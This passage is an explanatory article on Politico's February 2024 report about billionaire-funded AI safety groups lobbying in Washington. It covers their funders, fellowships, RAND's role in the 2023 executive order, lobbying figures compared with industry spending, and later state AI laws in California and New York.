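# Politico's February 2024 report on billionaire-funded AI safety lobbying

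## How AI safety money reached Washington before 2024

On 23 February 2024 the American news outlet Politico published *AI Doomsayers Funded by Billionaires Ramp up Lobbying*, by Brendan Bordelon, who covers the technology industry's influence in Washington. He wrote about nonprofits that feared advanced AI could lead to human extinction, got much of their money from technology billionaires, and had begun to lobby the US government directly. His report contributed to a debate, still going on in December 2026, over whether such groups protect the public or also serve the AI companies in which their donors have held stakes.

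In this debate, existential risk, or x-risk, means the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. AI safety groups here are organisations that work to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, mainly by trying to influence policy. Many have roots in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to choose where giving does most good. EA first focused on global poverty, infectious disease and animal welfare, and only later on the long-term future and AI, according to Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*.

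Bordelon had already written about the same donors in late 2023. Those reports covered less visible funding, which went to the salaries of technology advisers in government offices and the research budget of a large think tank.

### The funders and their ties to AI companies

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By October 2023 it had put more than $330 million into preventing harm from future AI models, Matsakis reported.

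Open Philanthropy (2017) explained its reasoning when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory. It expected AI progress to benefit society overall, but it worried about deliberate misuse and unintended consequences, and it thought a funder outside industry, universities and government was well placed to reduce both risks. It was willing to spend heavily on a small chance of a very large effect, and it judged that the cause would matter far more if AI transformed society within twenty years.

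Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype, doubted that AI was dangerous until March 2009. That month he spent four hours in an airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a leading voice on AI catastrophe, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. Tallinn gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where several "recommenders" state how much they value giving each applicant each additional dollar. An algorithm then allots money for each recommender in turn, and the funders can adjust the result. A project can do well under this method if it excites just one recommender, according to the fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023).

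Tallinn's donations funded $44 million of grants in 2023, against a commitment of $23.8 million, he wrote in *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (jaan, 2024). The largest grants had little to do with Washington, and the top ten recipients, which a reader listed beneath his post, included no Washington think tank. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and education nonprofit, came tenth with $909,000. However, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $291,000 in early 2023 for an AI governance project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

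Both donors had links to the companies whose work worried them. The OpenAI grant, $10 million a year for three years, gave Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, a seat on OpenAI's board. He and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected more benefit from this partnership than from the money itself. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

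By 2021 the Amodei siblings were running a new company, Anthropic. Anthropic (2021) announced that Tallinn had led its first large funding round, of $124 million, and that Moskovitz had taken part. Tallinn also joined the second round, which Anthropic said was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Tallinn had earlier invested in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and had sat on its board. According to Semafor, he passed up a board seat at Anthropic and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy.

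Unlike a grant to a nonprofit, which yields influence but no profit, shares in Anthropic could make their owners richer, whatever the motive for buying them. Moskovitz held his until 2025, when he transferred them to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Tallinn defended his investment by saying he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care", but by 2023 he had concluded that the plan had failed. He told Semafor that even Anthropic's models were too risky and that governments should cap the computing power companies may use to train new ones. Such a cap would also bind Anthropic, which weakens the charge of regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. The conflict of interest remains, however, because a donor can sincerely want limits and still gain if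 they turn out to be mild.

### Fellowships, think tanks and lobbying under US law

US tax law distinguishes between charities and advocacy organisations. A charity, or 501(c)(3), can offer donors a tax deduction, but it may not support candidates, and lobbying must not form a "substantial part" of its activities. Because that phrase is vague, most such charities can choose a numerical limit instead: 20 per cent of the first $500,000 of yearly spending on their charitable purpose, smaller shares above that, and never more than $1 million a year. An advocacy organisation, or 501(c)(4), may lobby without limit in pursuit of its social purpose, but its donors get no charitable deduction. Some groups therefore run one of each, as CAIS does with its lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund.

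For tax purposes, lobbying means trying to influence legislation. It does not include research that sets out the facts fully enough for readers to judge for themselves, even if the research ends in a recommendation, or technical advice that a congressional committee requests in writing. A think tank can therefore work on AI rules all year without any of that work counting toward its lobbying limit.

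A separate law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, governs disclosure and also covers contacts with senior officials about regulations and executive orders. In 2023 an organisation with its own staff lobbyists had to register once its lobbying costs passed $14,000 in a quarter. The Act defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. Each quarter, registered organisations report their lobbying spending, the issues they raised, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. The Act does not count testimony to Congress or written answers to an official's request for specific information as lobbying contacts.

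Fellowships do not appear in the lobbying register, because fellows work for the government office that hosts them while an outside organization pays their salaries. Tracing them requires searching grant databases and fellowship websites. The legal basis is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies, according to Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The government sometimes reimburses the outside organization. When Benjamin Buchanan moved from Georgetown University to the Biden White House under the Act, Georgetown kept paying him and the government reimbursed it each month, the Washington Examiner found from documents it obtained.

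### The October 2023 report on Horizon fellows

Bordelon's first report, in October 2023, was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit then about a year old. Horizon trains people with technical backgrounds, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*.

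Politico's main finding, according to Lazzaro's summary in Fortune, was that Open Philanthropy's money paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in places that mattered for AI policy. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading Congress's work on AI regulation with help from Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each of these three senators had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat on the Judiciary Committee who was involved in plans to license AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, on the House Science Committee and on the Senate Commerce Committee. Critics told Politico that this was a conflict of interest, and that focusing on distant risks would divert Congress from rules that would constrain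 technology firms sooner.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organization. Its founders had at first run the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up a legal entity and pay fellows themselves. He told Politico that Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training ...". The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative newswire, reproduced the reply.

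According to Open Philanthropy's own pages, the fellowship first ran under Open Philanthropy's name, and the organization recorded $2,869,940 for the 2022 cohort. Of the fifteen fellows listed, ten went to think tanks and similar nonprofits, three to federal agencies and two to Congress, including one to Heinrich's office. For the cohort starting work in 2023, Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* call for applicants offered policy training, interview coaching and introductions to hiring managers, with a standard stipend of $105,000 for all but junior fellows. Any renewal required agreement from Open Philanthropy, the fellow and the host.

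That is an active role, at least on paper. Most likely, Horizon's founders did the work as consultants while Open Philanthropy lent its name. If so, Levine's denial holds only for the foundation's own staff and for the cohorts that Horizon later ran alone. The word "placed", which critics often use, can also mislead, because fellows had to find a host willing to take them, and those who found none left the programme.

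Horizon continued to depend on Moskovitz and Tuna's money. It received $2.9 million in seed funding from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, another of the couple's nonprofits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon told the newspaper that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct the fellows' work. It has also said that it does not screen applicants for ideology. Some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, considered it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funders had an interest.

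A fellow in a senator's office helps with drafting, but the senator picks the fellow and can ignore the advice. The funder's preferences can enter more easily through recruitment. Open Philanthropy sought people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, and a programme that recruits on that basis will supply Congress with staff who already think the subject is important, even if nobody tells them what to conclude.

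### RAND and President Biden's executive order

Bordelon's December report was about the RAND Corporation, a think tank that works mostly for the US government. Its president, Jason Matheny, was the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, nearly all its funding, and he then served in the Biden White House, where he hired Buchanan, according to the Washington Examiner.

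Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 through two gifts, both on Muehlhauser's recommendation and both for Matheny to spend at his discretion. The first, in April, was $5.5 million for a technology policy training programme and a fund for research that policymakers could use. Open Philanthropy said that Matheny's earlier work on technology and security had impressed it. The second, described on Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* grant page, was $10.5 million in October, which Matheny divided among the training programme, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for the study of China.

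On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4 required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop guidelines for safe AI. It also required companies training the most powerful models to report that training and their safety test results to the government. This applied to general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

According to a hostile letter to Matheny from the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Politico reported that RAND staff, including a senior information scientist, had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for section 4. At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny told colleagues that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. RAND's spokesman described a smaller role,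 saying RAND had offered initial recommendations for some provisions.

One AI researcher told Politico that RAND had moved from technical assistance to influence by proposing key provisions rather than helping officials carry out their own priorities. Liberty Nation, a conservative commentary site, repeated the criticism. Nobody disputed that RAND had helped. The disagreement was over who had the ideas first, and the public record gives the critics some support. A RAND official made six policy recommendations to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, and the order Biden signed nearly six weeks later adopted all six, according to the Senate Commerce Committee letter. The record also weakens any suggestion of secrecy, since the official made the recommendations at a hearing.

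The money is harder to connect to the text of the executive order. The October gift came too late to have paid for much of the drafting, though the April research fund could have. Neither gift page mentions the order, and Matheny hardly needed instructions from a donor who had backed his work for years. In 2023 he was also one of the five members of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, one of the companies the order would affect. Under tax law, RAND's help with the order did not count toward its lobbying limit, because an executive order is not legislation.

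### New groups and a first lobbyist

The same autumn, several organisations with more openly political aims appeared in Washington. Matsakis described three of them in October 2023. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published research on frontier AI (the most advanced models). Rethink Priorities, an EA-linked think tank, funded it. Open Philanthropy had given Rethink Priorities $2.7 million the year before for work on AI governance. The entrepreneur Daniel Colson had launched the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute that August with anonymous donations from technology and finance. It had commissioned polls and met two dozen lawmakers, and it planned to begin formal lobbying soon. Americans for Responsible Innovation was advertising for staff and aimed to become a major player in AI policy.

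Not all of the money came from billionaires. Eric Gastfriend, who ran a telehealth company and co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, said he was funding the group entirely himself. Effective altruism (EA) linked these efforts more than any single donor did. Gastfriend had co-founded an EA student group at Harvard, and Colson had once helped lead a project to start such groups at every college. Colson had distanced himself from the movement since prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried, one of its biggest backers, with fraud in 2022.

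CAIS registered its first federal lobbyist, Matsakis noted, citing a public filing. Registration required CAIS to report its lobbying every quarter; the fellowships and the gifts to RAND had not required this of Open Philanthropy. CAIS was already well known for a one-sentence statement in May 2023, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Open Philanthropy was among its funders. Tallinn also gave it money and sat on its board, according to SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a profile for a Singapore conference on AI in December 2023. CAIS was a much smaller spender than Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's figures.

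## What the February 2024 report claimed and how it compares with the records

Outsiders can check much of what Bordelon wrote in February 2024 because lobbying is recorded in official registers, unlike fellowships and research grants, which leave few traces there. This account of his article relies on lobbying, tax and grant records, the groups' own statements, and commentary about the article, rather than on its text.

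The most detailed commentary, *Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, is hostile and appeared in The Technoskeptic, a magazine critical of the technology industry. According to the article, Bordelon wrote that two groups had each spent about $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023, and that the Future of Life Institute had spent $500,000 since 2020. The institute is a nonprofit known for its March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Critics of the campaign called it a "smokescreen" that would head off tougher regulation and hold back competitors.

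The two groups were the CAIS Action Fund and the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group that was active from 2023 to 2025 and sought binding federal AI safety law.

### What the groups reported spending

The figure of $100,000 in one quarter looks too high for the CAIS Action Fund. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in American politics, put the fund's lobbying for all of 2023 at $80,000, according to a TIME article reposted by a user named Espiritdescali. The fund's tax return, reproduced by the nonprofit database Siviq, also suggests the figure is too high. The fund spent $139,139 in total in 2023, including $106,636 on pay and benefits, so $100,000 of lobbying in one quarter would have been nearly three-quarters of its spending for the year. However, the gap is not large, and the fund was clearly preparing to grow. It raised $718,870 in 2023 and still had about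 $580,000 at the end of the year.

CAIP's figure is more plausible. The lobbying tracker Legis1 reports that the group disclosed $483,720 of lobbying between December 2023 and early 2025. If that total covers the six quarters from October 2023 to March 2025, the average is about $81,000 a quarter. Legis1's numbers may be unreliable, since it links one CAIP lobbyist to filings worth $531,720, more than the group's total.

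Legis1 also wrote that CAIP used only its own staff, but the group seems to have hired outside lobbyists too. *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a page in ProPublica's lobbying register, lists outside lobbyists for what is almost certainly the same organisation. One had been chief of staff to two Republican congressmen, and another had worked for the House Rules Committee. They filed reports for a third and a fourth quarter and then ended the engagement. The register doesn't list fees, but any payment to them would add to CAIP's spending on its own staff, which makes $100,000 in a quarter more plausible.

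The Future of Life Institute's $500,000 is harder to check. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* confirms that the institute hired outside lobbyists to work on AI policy, among them a former aide to two Democratic senators, but includes no amounts. The claimed sum averages $125,000 a year from 2020 to 2023, about the cost of one mid-level employee in Washington.

Bordelon's figures were of the right order of magnitude, and the operations were small and had only just begun. An exact match with the records would be surprising. ProPublica explains that lobbyists need only report their quarterly totals to the nearest $10,000, and that some organisations include money that should not be counted, such as the cost of lobbying state governments.

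### Which donor paid for which group

The "billionaires" in Bordelon's headline paid for different things. Moskovitz and Tuna's Open Philanthropy supported CAIS itself. Public grant records list Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund as a funder of CAIP and the CAIS Action Fund, the two organisations that did the lobbying. Tallinn's share of their budgets is unclear because the public copy of the Action Fund's tax return omits its donors' names.

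So the critics' usual target, Moskovitz, was further from the lobbyists than Tallinn was, though not entirely separate from them. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, was also the unpaid president of the Action Fund, and a lobbying arm benefits from its parent charity's research and reputation. CAIP also had ties to Tallinn's circle. The nonprofit database Impala lists Nate Soares on CAIP's board, and Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder, Yudkowsky, had won Tallinn over in 2009.

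Both donors had invested in Anthropic, so there is a question of a conflict of interest whichever of them funded the lobbying. But Tallinn is the better starting point for an argument that a donor's shares shaped the lobbying in late 2023, even though he called for a cap on computing power.

### How the spending compares with industry's

The Technoskeptic's main complaint was that Bordelon had left out what the other side spent. It assumed that the two groups would keep spending at the same rate for a full year, which gave $800,000, and added about $150,000 for the Future of Life Institute. It compared the total, just under $1 million, with the $957 million spent by organisations that lobbied on AI in 2023. On those figures, industry outspent the safety groups by about a thousand to one.

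OpenSecrets reached the $957 million figure by adding up what every organisation that lobbied on AI in 2023 spent on lobbying on all issues, according to Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*. The total therefore includes spending unrelated to AI. For example, the US Chamber of Commerce assigned 81 lobbyists to AI-related issues in 2023, more than any other organisation. Its filing with the U.S. Senate (2024) reports $19.08 million of lobbying in the last quarter of that year, but that sum also paid for its work on other issues. As Henshall (2024) acknowledged in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, the amount spent on AI is unknown because lobbyists do not have to break down their spending by issue.

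The Technoskeptic anticipated this objection and gave a more cautious estimate, which assumed that only a fifth of the money went to AI. The safety groups were still outspent 200 to one. Even a fifth, about $191 million, may be too high, since AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026).

The estimate for the safety groups is also too high, because neither CAIP nor the Action Fund lobbied at full pace throughout 2023. A more realistic total is $330,000, plus whatever CAIP paid its outside lobbyists. This includes $80,000 for the Action Fund, Bordelon's figure of $100,000 for CAIP and The Technoskeptic's figure of $150,000 for the Future of Life Institute. Since both figures in the ratio are too high, the true ratio could still be in the hundreds.

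In 2023, the safety groups spent a little over half as much on federal lobbying as three of the companies that build the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, together spent $610,000 that year, according to TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). Published totals for OpenAI alone differ. The Center for AI Policy put it at $380,000, which would leave $230,000 for the other two. The ratio did not hold in 2024, when the three companies spent $2.71 million.

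Both comparisons are fair. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models worried the safety groups most, did not vastly outspend them in late 2023. But the groups spent far less than Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft, each of which spent more than $10 million on lobbying that year. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest backer, so OpenAI had more resources on its side than its own filings show.

Counting lobbyists avoids the problem of dividing up budgets, but the counts include lobbying unrelated to AI safety. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found 566 organisations lobbying on AI-related issues in 2023, up from 272 the year before. They hired 3,410 lobbyists, or 2,136 people if those with several clients are counted only once. Of the 3,410, 85 per cent worked for companies or business associations. But Public Citizen's definition included self-driving cars and facial recognition, and only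 a fifth of the lobbyists represented technology firms. A hospital or an insurer that lobbied on AI may have had no view on extinction risk. The business presence has since grown. By 2025 more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*.

Lobbying totals also exclude most of the money that Bordelon had written about in 2023. Open Philanthropy's $16 million for RAND that year was nearly fifty times the three safety groups' estimated lobbying spending. Companies also spend money on influence outside registered lobbying. CAIP counted more than $1.5 million in political contributions from Microsoft's political action committee in 2023 and 2024.

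### The regulatory capture argument

The "smokescreen" charge combines a claim about motive with a claim about effect. The first is that donors with shares in AI companies fund safety campaigns to protect those shares. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made a version of this claim in letters to federal agencies in 2024. According to the Washington Examiner, he named Moskovitz and accused large AI companies of using fellows in government to advance an "anti-competitive agenda".

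Moskovitz's Anthropic stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million by the time he gave it to his charity in 2025, to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer stands to profit from it personally, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* requires staff who investigate grants to disclose relevant relationships and financial interests, and it bars all staff from trading in certain companies, but it does not cover donors' investments.

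Whatever its supporters' motives, a licence to develop AI can leave the largest firms better off, even though it burdens them too. It brings costs, such as safety tests, lawyers and delays, that vary little with the size of the company. OpenAI can spread them over a much larger revenue than a start-up can. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had advised the Biden White House, told Politico in October 2023 that limits on who may work on risky AI would favour the companies already in front. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Levine, argued the opposite. He said rules for frontier models would create costs specifically for rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and would spare smaller ones because their systems are less dangerous.

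The groups' filings help test this because they list the proposals the groups lobbied on. One filing on ProPublica's site, which repeats CAIP's usual wording, refers to the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, a plan by Senator Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Under the plan, an independent body would have licensed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, according to IDDP's *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI* (2023). The plan also called for legal accountability for harms, a public database of serious incidents, and researcher access to the data needed to evaluate models. CAIP later drafted its own licensing bill.

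In 2023 only a handful of companies could train a model as capable as GPT-4, so a licensing requirement set at that level would have applied to the leaders and almost nobody else, which supports Levine. But the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. If the threshold had stayed at GPT-4, start-ups and universities would soon have needed licences too, at about the time they became able to compete, and Venkatasubramanian would have been right. Whether licensing protects large firms depends heavily on whether the regulator raises the threshold as the technology advances, and on how much a licence costs to obtain.

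The large companies' behaviour also provides evidence, both for and against the capture argument. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023, as that argument would predict. But IBM and Meta led a campaign against strict rules, with support from the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch, as Bordelon later reported in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House AI task force, called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path". This opposition suggests that licensing would not have benefited all established technology companies. However, IBM and Meta had particular reasons to oppose it, because both released models that anyone could download and modify, and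 a licensing system built around a few closed models would have suited OpenAI much better.

The groups' public statements do not read like cover for the industry. In *AISN #28* (2023), the Center for AI Safety told its supporters that AI safety needed both research and regulation quickly, because neither would be enough alone. In *Vision into Action* (2024), the Future of Life Institute described the large technology companies as being in an "out-of-control race" and urged Congress to regulate the highest-risk systems before it was too late. CAIP wrote that those companies were trying to block every mandatory safeguard, when they could have helped make the rules more precise. These statements cannot prove what donors privately wanted, but a donor who hoped to prevent regulation would have had little reason to pay for lobbyists who asked for licences. Sincere campaigners might still win only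 mild rules.

### Present harms

Critics also argued that talk of extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and fraud. CAIP's filings partly support this. Seven of the eight that Legis1 examined listed the same purpose, reducing catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose AI. The exception concerned the AI Labeling Act, a bill by Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz on disclosing AI-generated content. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* also lists the bill. The Blumenthal and Hawley plan would also have covered some present harms through its provisions on facial recognition and legal accountability.

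One organisation's narrow focus does not show that it crowded out the rest. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, also lobbied on AI for the first time in 2023. Public Citizen counted 63 advocacy organisations with 425 lobbyists working on AI-related issues that year, while CAIP had a few lobbyists. If the safety groups did divert Congress, they did it by winning senior lawmakers' attention, which spending figures cannot measure.

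### Was Bordelon hostile to effective altruism?

Effective altruists disagreed about Bordelon's motives before the February article. Some regarded his 2023 reports as hit pieces, and one complained that Politico applied a lower standard to the movement's critics than to its defenders. Others thought he had a point, including one commenter who called it very reasonable to raise Open Philanthropy's links to AI companies through investments, board seats and marriage, and who did not think people who trusted the funder less were acting in bad faith.

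A member of the movement since 2011, who had compiled a list of Bordelon's articles, doubted that Bordelon was especially hostile. The member argued that Bordelon covered technology lobbies for a living and was just as critical of the others, and expected him to turn next to a different Silicon Valley lobby. The February article was again about AI safety groups, but the article on IBM and Meta followed within months. Bordelon had also covered the industry's side earlier, in a November 2023 Politico article with Hailey Fuchs on how AI policy had become a "goldmine" for lobbyists. Public Citizen cites that article in its study.

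When an effective altruist shared extracts from the article on IBM and Meta, a commenter objected that Bordelon still treated industry lobbying as normal and philanthropy as "weird and possibly nefarious". The label "doomsayers", which The Technoskeptic also objected to, partly supports this. But in the extracts Bordelon calls the companies' campaign a "new influence web", which is hardly neutral, and credits it with making key lawmakers back away from their earlier worries about AI. The subjects Bordelon chose over those months suggest a reporter who follows lobbying money wherever it comes from. The stronger complaint is about the February article alone. If, as The Technoskeptic wrote, it gave no figure for industry's lobbying, readers could not tell from it that $100,000 a quarter was a small sum by Washington's standards.

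## What happened to the groups in 2024 and 2025

By May 2024 Bordelon was reporting that the safety groups were losing in Washington to a campaign against strict rules, led by IBM and Meta. The campaign's backers had spent tens of millions of dollars on it. Their lobbyists argued that AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to human survival, and that tight regulation would give America's lead in AI to China.

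### Congress loses interest in strict rules

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk and called himself "freaked out" by frontier models. In 2024, as co-chair of the House AI task force, he told Politico that fear alone was not enough to justify legislation and that he wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent. His Republican counterpart, Obernolte, said lawmakers had become more realistic and that the dangers did not include "an army of evil robots". Senator Todd Young said people grew more comfortable with the government's existing measures as they learned more about the models. Young had an AI fellow in his office in 2023, but the fellowship had evidently not made him a campaigner for tougher rules. However, the measures he approved of presumably included the executive order that RAND had helped to write.

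The Center for AI Safety passed this news on to its supporters without disputing it. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #35* quoted Politico's account of Christopher Padilla, IBM's chief lobbyist, who thought his side had outmanoeuvred a safety lobby that had fewer ties to Washington and understood it less well. The newsletter also relayed a Time report that OpenAI and Anthropic, which called for regulation in public, tended to favour permissive or voluntary rules in private meetings.

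Others agreed with Padilla, who had an interest in boasting. Later that year, lawmakers and lobbyists told the Associated Press that the industry's campaign had worked, citing the lack of movement on any bill to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Much of the campaign consisted of briefings on how the technology worked. Varun Krovi, who ran government relations for the CAIS Action Fund, recommended the same method because lawmakers trust people who answer their questions without asking for a vote. The Action Fund had far fewer people to do this than the industry did. Public Citizen counted 3,101 federal lobbyists working on AI in 2024, up from 2,210 a year earlier.

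Lobbying was only one reason for the inaction. The 2023–24 Congress passed unusually few laws of any kind, so AI bills might have stalled even without organised opposition.

### Senator Cruz's letters

Republicans also used Bordelon's reporting. In July 2024 Ted Cruz wrote to the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation and other agencies about technology money that paid for AI staff in the Biden administration, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). On 13 September he wrote to Matheny at RAND. That letter is on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, and the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) names Cruz as its author.

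Cruz took his account of RAND's drafting work from Politico's December 2023 report. He cited the February 2024 article for RAND's link to Open Philanthropy, which he called "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI. That description was wrong, because Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, not the companies. Cruz correctly said that Matheny sat on Horizon's board.

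The critics of the safety groups in Bordelon's report had worried about conflicts of interest and neglected harms, but Cruz's main charge was censorship. He described section 4 of the executive order as a plan to control speech. He gave RAND two weeks to identify everyone who had worked on the order and every federal grant or contract RAND had received since January 2021 for research on AI or misinformation. The section's central requirements concerned the safety of models, so his charge relied heavily on RAND's other work, including a paper that suggested the government consider basic content moderation requirements for AI platforms.

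Cruz later asked the Justice Department to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit. He argued in a letter, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), that the nonprofit had lobbied American officials and commented on federal proposals without registering as a foreign agent. By then Donald Trump had won the presidency, and he soon cancelled the executive order.

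### California and New York

Outside organisations can formally sponsor a bill in California. The CAIS Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice sponsored SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test them for the ability to cause critical harm and take precautions against it, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office.

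Some of Wiener's fellow Democrats opposed the bill. Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren told Governor Gavin Newsom that it had "very little public safety benefit", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought that rules for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

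Newsom's complaint that the bill singled out the biggest developers was almost the reverse of the regulatory capture argument. Start-ups and academics who opposed the bill feared for smaller firms and open-source software. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and persistent critic of the safety groups, took their side in *2024*, her review of the year for Techdirt. She noted that the Center for AI Safety had once proposed banning open-source models trained with more than 10²³ computing operations, a limit that Meta's Llama 2 had already exceeded. Her example supports the worry that a fixed threshold soon covers ordinary models, although SB 1047 set its threshold far higher.

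In 2025 Wiener returned with a milder bill, SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, joined by the Secure AI Project, which works on state legislation. Anthropic supported the bill. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, late amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Developers would also send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models instead of publishing the assessments. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto. The announcement from the Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as good for both safety and innovation.

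New York's RAISE Act was also weakened before it became law. Two Democratic legislators, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, worked closely with the Secure AI Project on a stronger bill, which the legislature passed. Governor Kathy Hochul then began negotiations by proposing a text almost identical to SB 53 and got most of what she wanted, according to City & State New York (2025). She signed the act on 19 December 2025. Eight days earlier, Trump had directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy of a light national standard, according to the law firm Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The act covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

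One part of the capture argument does not apply to a revenue threshold, which does not catch more start-ups as computing gets cheaper. The laws that passed were mild, which fits the critics' other prediction, that the safety campaign would prevent tougher rules. But the safety groups had asked for stricter rules, and industry pressure helped to weaken both bills.

Congress nearly blocked such laws. House Republicans had advanced a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate stripped it from a budget bill in July 2025. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America credited pressure from a wide range of groups, including the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). These organisations were much larger and better known than any of the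 AI safety groups, and most had no particular interest in the risk of human extinction.

### The Center for AI Policy's programme

CAIP concentrated on Congress. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, thought no other institution could both overrule companies worth billions and make decisions that would last. He described the group's record in a May 2025 appeal for donations, so his account of its successes deserves some caution.

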